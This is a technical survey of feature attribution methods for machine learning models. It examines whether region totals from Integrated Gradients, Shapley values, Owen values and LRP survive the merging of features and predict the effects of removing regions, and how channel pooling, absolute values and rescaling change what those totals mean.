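### An axiom from cost sharing

Integrated Gradients is a version of a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and that economists use to divide joint costs. One of the axioms behind it is closely related to the merging test. When the cost depends only on the total quantity ordered, this axiom requires each customer to pay in proportion to their own quantity. If a water company's costs depend only on the total number of litres, for example, every household pays the same price per litre. Two households that order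 under one name then pay the same total as before, and their neighbours' bills don't change.

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* illustrates the axiom with three equal sources of electric current that generate heat proportional to the square of the total current. Each source should get a third of the heat, and combining two of them should not change the share of the third. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on this example because the square contains only products of two currents. With currents of 1, the heat is 9 and each source gets 3. After the merge, the pair gets 6 and the third source still gets 3. The methods differ when the output is the cube of the total current. The output is then 27 and each source gets 9, but after the merge Shapley values give the pair 17 and the third source 10, while Integrated Gradients gives them 18 and 9.

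Sun and Sundararajan report that, in cost sharing, Aumann-Shapley is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with the dummy axiom, scale invariance and additivity. Additivity means that when two cost functions are added, each participant's share of the total is the sum of its shares under the two functions.

The economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin object that the axiom about equal prices is not very natural, because it covers only some cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also concede that it seems more sensible for costs than for machine learning. It suits investments of the same kind, such as dollars in a common fund. Pixel brightnesses might count as one kind, but temperature and wind speed are different kinds.

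Researchers have disagreed about whether the uniqueness carries over to machine learning. In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan suspected that it did but had not proved it. Cost-sharing theory assumes that costs start from zero and only rise as people order more, whereas a model can start from any baseline and its output can fall. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues argued on different grounds that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike. In 2021 Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found counterexamples using paths that are straight whenever two features have the same baseline and input values but bend otherwise.

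A year later Lundstrom, Razaviyayn and Tianjian Huang challenged a more basic claim, that only path methods satisfy the usual axioms. They also rejected a later proof by Sundararajan and Najmi, which used the proportionality axiom, because it applied a cost-sharing theorem without accounting for how attribution differs from cost sharing.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2023 paper repairs the uniqueness result by adding an axiom. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative value if the output never falls along any path that moves each feature steadily from baseline to input. For a broad class of networks, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. The result is a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients only for people who accept the axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is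 a single best attribution method.

### Merging under LRP

For LRP, the outcome depends on the rule. In the earlier neuron f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃), with all inputs equal to 1, x₁ and x₃ contribute 2 and −1 separately, but 1 when merged into a single feature. This equals the contribution of x₂, so any rule that gives equal relevance to features with equal contributions and equal weights now assigns each of the two features 1, half of the output. The table compares this with the region totals from before the merge.

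| Method | Total of {x₁, x₃} | Merged value |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 1 |
| Positive-only rule | 4/3 | 1 |
| Squared weights | 5/3 | 1 |
| Absolute contributions | 3/2 | 1 |
| Uniform split | 4/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 7/6 | 1 |

Only the basic rule passes, because the amounts that determine its shares are additive. Adding 2 and −1 gives 1 whether it is done before or after the division. The positive-only rule discards the −1 when the features are separate, so x₁'s share is based on the full 2. When the features are merged, the −1 has already reduced the 2 to 1, and no negative amount remains to be discarded. The alpha-beta rule fails more seriously. It doubles the positive shares, and after the merge there are no negative contributions to offset them, so the values sum to 4 instead of 2 unless the software handles this case separately.

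In a deep network, merging input features changes nothing above the lowest layer, so the neurons there receive the same relevance as before. Only the rule that redistributes relevance from these neurons to the pixels affects the test. If the lowest layer uses the basic rule, every region passes, whatever rules the higher layers use. Adding a stabiliser to the denominator doesn't change this, because merging leaves the denominator the same. Under the positive-only rule, a region passes when its members' contributions to each neuron all have the same sign, which is unlikely for a large patch of an image. Under the flat and squared-weights rules, regions generally fail.

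### Categories split into columns

The merging test is most clearly useful in practice for tabular data. Many models accept only numbers, so people use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical variable such as colour with one column per category. A red car has a 1 in the "red" column and a 0 in the others. An attribution method then returns a value for each column, and people usually add these values to get one for colour.

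Summing Shapley values computed for separate columns can give different totals for models that make identical predictions on real data. Suppose a decision tree predicts 1 for fast red cars and 0 for all others, and we explain its prediction for a fast red car against a slow green baseline. The tree checks the red column and the speed. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2. A second tree checks that the green column is 0, that the red column is 1, and then the speed. All three are necessary, so each gets 1/3, and colour totals 2/3. The trees differ only on cars that are both red and green, which don't exist but are created when the columns are switched separately. If the columns are switched together, colour gets 1/2 for both trees.

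Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, argue from the principle that a variable's explanation should not depend on its encoding. They prove that the Shapley value of the encoded columns as a group equals that of the original variable without encoding. The sum of the columns' individual Shapley values generally does not. Since all the values must add up to the same prediction, an error in one variable's sum also distorts the values of other variables.

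This was tested on a linear model with three continuous variables, whose weights depend on another variable with three categories. The sign of the summed value depended on whether the encoding used a column for every category or left one out, as statisticians often do, and it was often the opposite of the true sign. The errors were large for almost all of the 1,000 new cases tested.

The effect was milder on real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on four categorical variables from census records: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 5,000 randomly chosen people, they ranked the variables by the sum over columns and by the group value. The two rankings differed for 10% of these people. For one person, education was important by the sum but unimportant by the group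 value. Someone who reads explanations one at a time would not know which ones are affected.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, call summing encoded features "a common misconception". They reach the same conclusion as Amoukou and colleagues for a different kind of Shapley value, which fills in missing features while ignoring their correlation with the known ones. Their remedy is the Owen value, which averages over orders as the Shapley value does, but only those in which the members of each group are consecutive.

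In x₁x₂x₃ with the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, four of the six orders keep x₁ and x₂ together. The feature x₃ comes last in two of them, and x₁ and x₂ come last in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for x₁, 1/4 for x₂ and 1/2 for x₃. The pair totals 1/2, the same as its merged value. Filom and colleagues prove that the Owen values of the columns always sum to the Shapley value of the original variable. In the second car tree, the red and green columns get 1/4 each, so colour gets the correct 1/2.

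The Owen value and the two-step Shapley value both make the members' values add up to the group's value, but this is not the only criterion for such a repair. The two-step Shapley value divides part of the group's value equally among the members, so it can give credit to a column that the model never uses, whereas the Owen value gives that column zero.

However, one must choose the groups before computing anything, because the values depend on them. With {x₂, x₃} as a group instead, the Owen value of x₁ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. This is not a problem for colour, where the groups come with the data, but for an image it means that one cannot compute a single heatmap and then draw regions on it at will.

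People who only need the group value can compute it directly, without computing a value for each column. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) adapted a fast algorithm for decision trees so that all columns of a variable switch together, which the SHAP library did not support at the time. Grouping also reduces computation for models in general, because the number of terms in the Shapley formula doubles with each additional player. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³.

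### A defect or a different question?

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of ordinary Shapley values, because it takes longer to compute and is not a proper Shapley value for the groups. Yet they write that a disagreement between this sum and the group's Shapley value does not invalidate either number.

When the division into features is a clerical matter, there is a strong case for calling the sum's dependence on it a defect. Someone asking about the influence of colour does not want an answer that depends on how many columns encode colour, so they need the group value rather than the sum.

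Pixels are harder because the merged value depends on how the rest of the image is grouped. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all 1,000 pixels of an image have their actual values, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of the pixels in a 100-pixel region then sum to 1/10. Merging the region into one feature and leaving the other 900 pixels separate, as in the group formula of Amoukou and colleagues, gives the region 1/901. Also merging the rest of the image into a single background region, as Jullum and colleagues would, gives it 1/2. Each number is a correct Shapley value for a different set of players. Game theorists expect this, and some study which players gain or lose by joining forces. On this view, the total of 1/10 applies to a game with 1,000 separate pixels, and there is no reason it should match the value from a game with two regions.

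The result also depends on what replaces the group. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays $1 per click on search pages and $0.01 per click on other websites. Both prices double. Clicks on search pages stay at 100, while those on other websites rise from 100 to 10,000, so total spending goes from $101 to $400. If the average price per click replaces the two prices, it falls from about $0.51 to $0.04, and its Shapley value is about −$2,397. Attributing the change to the two prices separately and adding the results gives +$150.50. Sun and Sundararajan consider the sum more meaningful, and rightly so, since both prices went up. The sum also passes the merging test. If the two prices change together as one group and the two click counts as another, the prices again get $150.50, because the formula contains only products of two variables. The misleading result comes from replacing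 the prices with an average that also depends on the clicks.

Integrated Gradients avoids most of these difficulties because its region totals do not depend on how one groups the other features. But its success in the test depends on merging the members so that they all move from baseline to input at the same rate. Suppose instead that x₁ = t and x₂ = t². Both still go from 0 to 1, but the model x₁x₂x₃ becomes t³x₃, and the merged feature gets an attribution of 3/4 instead of 2/3. Moving at the same rate is a natural choice for the brightness of neighbouring pixels, but only a convention for age and income.

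Passing the test also has a drawback. Friedman and Moulin's work on cost sharing includes a requirement called demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature should not lower its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy this requirement, but Integrated Gradients does not. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input at (1, 3). If that input rises to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but the first input's attribution falls to 0 because the second input is now smaller along the whole path. The first input's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

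For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, a gap between a region's total and its merged value means that the model contains an interaction of three or more features that crosses the region's boundary. A gap of zero does not rule out such interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Even when the two values agree, they may differ from the change in output caused by removing the region. In x₁x₂x₃, for example, Integrated Gradients gives the pair 2/3 both ways, but setting the pair to zero removes the entire output.

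## Removing a region: does its total predict the change?

The removal test compares a region's total attribution with the change in the model's output when the baseline replaces that region. For example, if a heatmap gives the dog in a photograph 60% of the score, one might expect painting over the dog to reduce the score by 60%.

Ancona and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal property, Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set S that contains exactly n features,

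Σ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline)

where the sum runs over the features in S. If n is the number of all features, S can only be the whole input, and the equation becomes conservation. If n = 1, the equation is the definition of occlusion, so occluding one feature at a time satisfies it automatically. Most regions people care about lie somewhere between one pixel and the whole image, where neither fact helps.

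### Seven removals and three numbers

This example again uses the model f = x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Each of the seven possible removals (three single features, three pairs, and all three together) changes the output from 1 to 0. The table compares this change with the removed features' totals under three choices of attribution value.

| Value of each feature | Total for one feature | Total for a pair | Total for all three | Error summed over the seven removals |
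|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (occlusion) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1/3 (Integrated Gradients, Shapley) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Actual change | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Occlusion correctly predicts the change when a single feature is removed, Integrated Gradients when the whole input is removed, and a value of 1/2 per feature when a pair is removed. The 1/2 values also give the smallest error overall, but they sum to 3/2 and so violate conservation. No choice is right in all three columns, because single features require each value to be 1 and the whole input requires the three values to sum to 1.

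The reverse test inserts a region into the baseline. Inserting only x₁ and x₂ leaves the output at 0. The pair therefore accounts for all of the output under removal and none of it under insertion, and its total of 2/3 lies in between. Removal counts in full every interaction that touches the region, insertion counts only those entirely inside it, and the Shapley total includes a share of each interaction that crosses the boundary.

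When features are redundant, removing one can change the output less than inserting it into the baseline does. Suppose the model returns the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, and the baseline for each is 0. Removing either input changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a value of 0, yet removing both reduces the output to 0. Inserting either one into the baseline raises the output by 1. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/2, which overstates the effect of removing it and understates the effect of inserting it. A face detector that needs only one visible eye would behave roughly like this.

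Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and occlusion) satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In a linear model, removing a feature removes only its own term, so the effect of removing any set of features is the sum of their terms. If the model is not linear, they argue, some pair of features must have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. One value per feature then cannot match the effects of removing each feature alone and both together. In general, N features have only N attribution values, which would have to match the effects of 2ᴺ − 1 possible removals.

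A model does not have to be linear for a region's total to predict the change. The model x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear but has no interaction between its features, and both occlusion and Integrated Gradients pass for every n. Gradient times input fails because at x₁ = 3 it gives the first feature 18, although removing that feature lowers the output by only 9. So for methods that cover the whole change from baseline to input, the totals fail because of interaction, not curvature.

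### How far the totals miss

Since no method can pass on a typical deep network, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For a given input and a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the sets' totals and the changes in output. They let n run from 1 to about 80% of all features and averaged over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks date from 2017 or earlier:

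- two kinds of network for handwritten digits, each with four activation functions;
- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs;
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, on ImageNet photographs;
- two networks that judge whether a film review is positive.

Occlusion's correlation was necessarily perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though on the simpler networks it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP instead for the joint effects of many features. DeepLIFT closely matched Integrated Gradients, except on a review network that multiplies internal signals. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change.

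Ancona and colleagues deleted the pixels of one handwritten zero in order of attribution. Deleting them in the order given by occlusion lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by Integrated Gradients had lowered it more. They explain that single pixels in the empty centre of the zero matter little, while several together matter a good deal. This is the same redundancy as in the model that returns the larger input. In the shallower of the two review networks, by contrast, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n, so each word must have contributed nearly independently of the others.

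But these random sets are scattered pixels, and people mostly total connected regions. A hundred sets are also a tiny sample of the possible ones. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, therefore cut each image into segments and removed random sets of segments. They repeated both versions of the measurement 100 times on 256 images from each of eight datasets. The segment version had the higher signal-to-noise ratio on all eight, and the difference was largest on the three with images of 224 by 224 pixels. On those three, it also ranked the 14 attribution methods more consistently across images.

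This makes the segment version more stable, but it does not quite measure region totals, because Gevaert and colleagues give each segment the average of its pixels' values instead of the sum. The average and the sum lead to the same correlation only when the segments have equal area. Their printed formula also takes absolute values before averaging, although they do not mention this in the text.

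Correlation is also a lenient criterion. Like tests that use only the order of the features, it is unaffected by the scale of the values. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change it either, because all the sets in one comparison have the same number of features. Even a perfect correlation therefore does not show that the totals have the right magnitude. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still defines fidelity as this correlation.

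A stricter measure is infidelity, the mean squared gap between predicted and actual change. Sarpong and Commey write it as

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and φ holds one weight per feature, so that the product Iᵢφᵢ is feature i's predicted contribution to the change. This measure does register values that are twice too large. However, Gevaert and colleagues first multiply the predictions by whichever factor fits best, in order to compare methods with different scales, and errors of scale then disappear from the score again.

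### One value per feature, or one per group

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how small the errors can get if one is free to choose the attribution values. Their subject is self-attributing models, which compute a prediction as a sum of contributions from groups of features, so that the explanation is part of the model. In the simplest kind, every group is a single feature. They measure how well the contributions match a target function with two errors:

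- The insertion error of a set S is the gap between the change in the target when S enters an empty input and the sum of the contributions of all groups inside S.
- The deletion error is the gap between the change when S leaves the full input and the sum of the contributions of all groups that S touches.

You et al. add up the deletion and insertion errors separately over all possible sets of features. For a product of d features, they express the smallest possible total deletion error as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They do the same for the insertion error of a sum of two products that share a third of the features. They prove that solving a companion problem gives a lower bound on the error, but their theorems don't establish how fast the error grows. They compute the values for up to 20 features, fit exponential curves to them, and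 label the exponential growth a conjecture. In the fitted curves, each extra feature multiplies the error by about 1.9 for the product and 1.2 for the sum of two products.

For the single product, one can settle the matter by hand. All features play the same role, so equal values are among the best choices. The total error is smallest when each value is 1 divided by d/2 (rounded up), and it then equals

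C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of d features. This gives 2 for three features, the error in the third row of the table, and 184,755 for twenty. The growth is therefore exponential in this case.

The number of removals also grows exponentially, so this is less bad than it sounds. There are 1,048,575 ways to remove some of twenty features, and the average error per removal is about 0.18, compared with 0.29 for three features. In the other example, which has 18 features, giving every feature a value of zero leaves a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set, because nearly every partial input produces an output of zero. An explanation made of zeros is useless, so a low average error over all sets is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

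The positive result of You and colleagues is that suitable groups remove the error entirely. If the target is a polynomial whose terms fall into m groups of interacting features, then m contributions, one per group, are enough to predict the effect of every insertion and deletion exactly. For x₁x₂x₃, a single group of all three features with a contribution of 1 is enough. Removing the pair {x₁, x₂} breaks up this group and lowers the output by 1, while inserting only that pair leaves the group incomplete and the output unchanged. The groups may overlap, and a function with many interactions may need a great many of them. In effect, the theorem gives each interaction its own entry in the explanation instead of dividing it among its features.

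The lower bounds are theorems about self-attributing models, but the proofs use only the fact that each feature has one number, so the bounds also hold for any list of attribution values for a finished model that computes the same function. They do not limit how accurately a self-attributing model can predict. In You et al.'s definition, the coefficients may depend on the whole input, so such a model can return the right output for every input, even though the paper says that models with one contribution per feature "cannot model even simple polynomials". However, the model can't provide contributions that predict the effect of every removal.

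The Sum-of-Parts system learns groups of features for each image, runs an existing classifier on each group separately, and adds up the weighted results. On a version of ImageNet, its error rate was 26.7%, the lowest of the self-attributing models compared, while the original classifier's was 9.7%. The groups' contributions sum exactly to the system's prediction, but they don't necessarily predict what happens when someone removes a group from the image, because the system would then choose new groups and weights.

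### Small changes instead of removals

People also use attributions to predict the effect of smaller changes, such as raising an applicant's income a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that is both complete and linear can be uninformative about this effect. A method is complete if its values sum to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, a feature's value depends only on that feature's own part of the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

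Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and the model's output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness then requires an attribution of 1. One such model's output might rise steadily between the two points, while another's might climb to 3 and still be falling when the feature reaches 1. Increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but the attribution is 1 for both.

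Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone which kind the model shows. The user's worst-case success rates over the possible models, one for each kind, sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem requires a class of models that contains simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input.

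A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution could be used to tell which direction would raise the output, or whether the output would change much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images.

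The result also holds for sets of features. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, with no interactions, so with a single baseline input their region totals exactly match the change from removing the region. A region total can therefore perfectly predict the effect of removing the region and still give no information about the effect of making it slightly brighter, a point that Proposition 4 of Ancona et al. does not cover. These counterexamples are among the simplest non-linear models, although You et al. describe the theorem as a result about highly complex models, in contrast to their own simple polynomials.

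Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output changes when the watermark is altered slightly, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. Checking the effect of removing one particular region takes only two runs, one with the region and one without.

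*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum. The proof starts from the observation that equally good models can rely on such features differently, so it concerns the choice between models more than the totals for any one model.

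### Unnatural inputs

Critics of removal tests object that covering an object with a grey patch differs from photographing the scene without it. The model never saw such patched images in training, so its output may change because of the patch rather than because the object is hidden.

Masking irrelevant parts of an image can change a classifier's prediction even when the relevant object stays visible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes a picture of a car for which the class probability fell by almost 100%, to 0.003, when only the background was greyed out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan in which a classifier correctly finds a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's answer changed to "healthy", although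 the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy".

Masking can also understate the effect of removing a region. In the 2019 experiments, classifiers recognised objects under a blur or a grey patch three times as well as objects that a generative model had replaced with plausible background.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking isolated pixels at random was enough to lower the class score, although the effect weakened as the masks grew. This is another reason to test segments instead of random sets of pixels.

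Defenders of the test reply that the change in output is a fact about the model whether or not the altered image looks natural, as long as one specifies what replaced the region. An image that looks odd to people also may not be odd to the network. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) argues that this depends on what the particular network has learned. More importantly, many attribution methods also use altered images. Shapley values come from images that are part original and part baseline, and Integrated Gradients from faded copies of the image. Anyone who rejects the removal test because its inputs are unnatural should therefore distrust these attribution values too. LRP and gradient times input evaluate only the original image, but they offer no guarantee about removal.

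These replies defend the number but not the usual reading of it. If a grey patch alone lowers the score, the fall is not the contribution of the object underneath. One can try to make the removal more neutral, and each way of doing so has a cost:

- **Better replacements.** Inpainting produces more natural images, but the result then depends on a second model. Gevaert and colleagues compared simpler fillings on ImageNet. When they deleted the most important pixels first, scores with a constant colour and with random values had a correlation of 0.85. When they inserted the most important pixels first, it was only 0.54.
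- **Training on incomplete inputs.** *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that text classifiers coped much better with missing words if their training had included texts with words removed. This held for every way of removing words that the paper tried. It requires training a new model, though, and the explanation is then about that model. Gevaert and colleagues reject a related procedure, which retrains the model after each removal, because the new model can switch to other evidence in the image.
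- **Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and fit a linear correction to its class scores, so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the full inputs. It is cheap and reduces the bias. But the fit rewards keeping the original class even when the mask happens to cover the evidence for it, so it could also hide some real effects of removal.

The choice of architecture is of limited help. To justify the black patches in their experiments, You and colleagues cite earlier findings that image transformers mostly keep their predictions when parts of an image are missing. But the classifier that stopped detecting the tumour was also an image transformer.

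### Averages over contexts

Another objection is that region totals were never meant to predict the effect of removing the region. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many contexts, and removing the feature from the complete input measures its effect in only one of them. On this view, 2/3 is a reasonable summary for the pair x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃, whose effect is 1 when x₃ is present and 0 when it is absent.

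This is correct for single features, so a failed removal test does not show an error in the Shapley values, but one has to specify the average. Sarpong and Commey report that, for any given distribution of changes to the input, the attribution with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares problem. If all seven removals in the x₁x₂x₃ example are equally likely, this solution gives each feature 1/2, so the pair's total is 1 instead of 2/3.

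For regions the defence has a more serious problem, because a sum of averages for single features need not be an average effect of the region. Consider

f = x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃

with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0. Removing x₁ and x₂ together leaves it at 0, and inserting them into an empty input also leaves it at 0. The pair therefore has no effect as a unit, whether x₃ is present or not, and any average of its effects must be 0. Yet the Shapley values are −1/6 for x₁, 1/3 for x₂ and −1/6 for x₃, so the pair's total is 1/6. Integrated Gradients gives the same three values.

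The 1/6 comes from cases where the region is only partly present. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ each include that feature's effect when the other is missing, and Integrated Gradients uses gradients at inputs where both are partly present. A reader who sees a total for "the dog" is probably thinking of the whole dog, though the effect of part of a region may also be of interest.

If the region is treated as a single feature, its Shapley value averages over effects of the whole region. If the rest of the image is also treated as a single feature, that value is the mean of the removal effect and the insertion effect. In the x₁x₂x₃ example, these effects are 1 and 0, so the mean is 1/2. Reporting them separately is more informative because it shows that removing the pair lowers the output from 1 to 0, while inserting the pair alone leaves the output at 0.

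## Signs, absolute values and region size

The merging test and the removal test both use signed sums, in which negative values offset positive ones. People often take absolute values, drop the negative values or divide by area before reading a region's total. These steps change what the number means and can reverse the ranking of two regions.

### Pooling the channels of a pixel

Suppose the red, green and blue channels of a pixel have attribution values of +3, −2 and 0. The table shows six common ways to combine them.

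| Pooling function | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | How much did the channels contribute on balance? |
| Sum of absolute values | 5 | How large were the contributions, regardless of direction? |
| Sum of positive values | 3 | How much did the channels that raised the output add? |
| Sum of squares | 13 | Which pixels have a few very large values? |
| Maximum | 3 | What did the most favourable channel contribute? |
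| Mean | 1/3 | How much did each channel contribute on average? |

Only the signed sum preserves conservation, but the mean differs from it by a constant factor. If every pixel has three channels, the pixel means add up to a third of the prediction, and multiplying by three restores the total. No constant factor corrects the other four functions, because their error depends on how much the channels of each pixel cancel out.

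Squaring also changes the unit, so a contribution in bicycle rentals becomes one in squared rentals, which one can't compare with the prediction. The maximum across a pixel's channels can have the wrong sign. For channel values of +2, −3 and 0, the maximum is +2, although the pixel as a whole lowered the output by 1.

People can show opposing evidence and keep conservation by reporting the positive and negative parts as two numbers, +3 and −2, which add up to the signed sum. But some uses require a single non-negative number per pixel, such as the comparison of heatmaps with object outlines in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

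### Absolute values before or after summing

Now take a region of two pixels, one with channels +3, −2 and 0 and the other with +1, −4 and 0. Its signed total is −2. The absolute total depends on when one removes the signs:

| Absolute values taken | Calculation | Region total |
|---|---|---|
| For each channel | 5 + 5 | 10 |
| After summing each pixel's channels | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| After summing the whole region | \|1 − 3\| | 2 |

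Taking absolute values later in the aggregation can only lower the result or leave it the same, because values of opposite sign may already have cancelled. The positive part behaves similarly and gives 4, 1 or 0 here. An absolute total therefore means little unless the reader knows at which level the absolute values were taken. It also fails the merging test for any method, including Integrated Gradients, whenever a region contains values of both signs.

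Summing absolute values also accumulates noise. Suppose 40,000 background pixels have values of +0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their signed sum will usually be within a few tenths of zero, but the sum of their absolute values is 40.

Absolute values are useful because a signed sum can be zero even when there are strong effects in opposite directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps an absolute version beside the signed one for this reason, although the cancellation there is between samples. Reporting both sums is the safest choice, since a reader who sees a small signed sum and a large absolute sum knows to check whether the difference comes from real opposing effects or noise.

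### Two comparisons of channel pooling

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared pooling functions on networks that detect fungal infection and missing skin in barley grains. They applied 13 attribution methods, plus an average of them, and pooled the attributions across the three colour channels by the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. No function was best throughout, but the root mean square did best overall on one measure of agreement with hand-drawn outlines of the defects.

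Some methods, such as the plain gradient, were sensitive to the choice of pooling function, while one version of LRP was not. This is probably because that version uses the flat rule in its lowest layer, which gives the three channels of a pixel the same value, so all four functions agree apart from the sign. Tětková and colleagues advise choosing the pooling function first, according to what the map should show, and then looking for a method that works well with it.

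A pathology study found much less difference. In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) explained a model that detects dead tissue in microscope images of rat liver. They multiplied activations by gradients in ten layers of the network and pooled the channels of each layer by mean absolute value, mean or variance. They enlarged the ten maps to the size of the image, added them up and compared the result with outlines drawn by pathologists. The three functions performed almost identically. With each, 40% to 50% of the highlighted area lay inside the outlines, and this share barely changed with the number of pixels highlighted.

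This result provides little evidence about region totals. Before the comparison, Bertolini and colleagues replaced each value with its rank within the image tile and kept only the pixels above a threshold, so only the order of the pixels affected the score. Equal scores don't show that the maps were alike, because two maps can score the same while covering different halves of a lesion. The study tested one kind of damage in one organ with one model, and it pooled internal channels rather than colours. It supports using any of the three functions to find dead tissue with this model, but the barley results show that this may not hold elsewhere.

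### Total or mean

Suppose a heatmap has a large faint region and a small strong one:

| Region | Pixels | Value per pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 40,000 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Object | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 |

The background has the larger total, but the object's mean is 30 times higher. Both rankings are correct because the total measures how much of the prediction the method assigns to a region, while the mean measures how concentrated that amount is.

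Of the two measures, only totals can be added across regions. The two regions have a combined total of 7 and a combined mean of about 0.00017, whereas their separate means sum to 0.0031. A mean also depends on how tightly one draws the border. If the object's outline includes 2,000 surrounding pixels with values of zero, its total stays at 3 but its mean falls from 0.003 to 0.001. However, a region can have a large total just because it is large.

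Lapuschkin and colleagues use a ratio to track what a network attends to as it learns the video game Breakout. They divide the mean relevance of an object's pixels, such as the ball's, by the mean relevance of all pixels in the frame. This equals the object's share of the relevance divided by its share of the area. If the image above has 50,176 pixels and the remaining ones have values of zero, the background has 57% of the relevance and 80% of the area, so its ratio is about 0.7. The object has 43% of the relevance and 2% of the area, so its ratio is about 21.

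The ratio is useful for detecting empty explanations, since the uniform split, which gives every pixel the same value, scores exactly 1 for every region. But the ratio becomes unstable when positive and negative values nearly cancel over the whole image, because the denominator is then close to zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues largely avoid this by using rules that create no negative relevance when the network's output is positive.

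### Enlarging and rescaling a map

Many methods produce a coarse map of, for example, 14 by 14 values, which software enlarges to the image's 224 by 224 pixels. If each value fills a block of 16 by 16 pixels, every region total becomes 256 times larger. Dividing by 256 corrects this. Smooth interpolation also spreads values across region borders, which the division can't undo.

The error matters more when adding maps of different sizes. If a 16 by 16 map and a 128 by 128 map have equal totals and both are enlarged to 512 by 512, the coarser map ends up with 64 times the total of the finer one and dominates their sum. When adding maps from several layers, first dividing each enlarged map by the factor by which its pixel count grew prevents this.

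Rescaling for display causes a similar problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide each game heatmap by its largest absolute value, so that the values lie between −1 and 1, and then enlarge it from 84 by 84 to 210 by 160 pixels. This multiplies all region totals within a frame by roughly the same factor, so one can still compare them, but the factor differs between frames, so comparisons across frames can reverse. For example, a region total of 3 in a frame whose largest absolute value is 0.01 becomes 300 after the division, while a total of 1 in a frame whose largest absolute value is 0.002 becomes 500.

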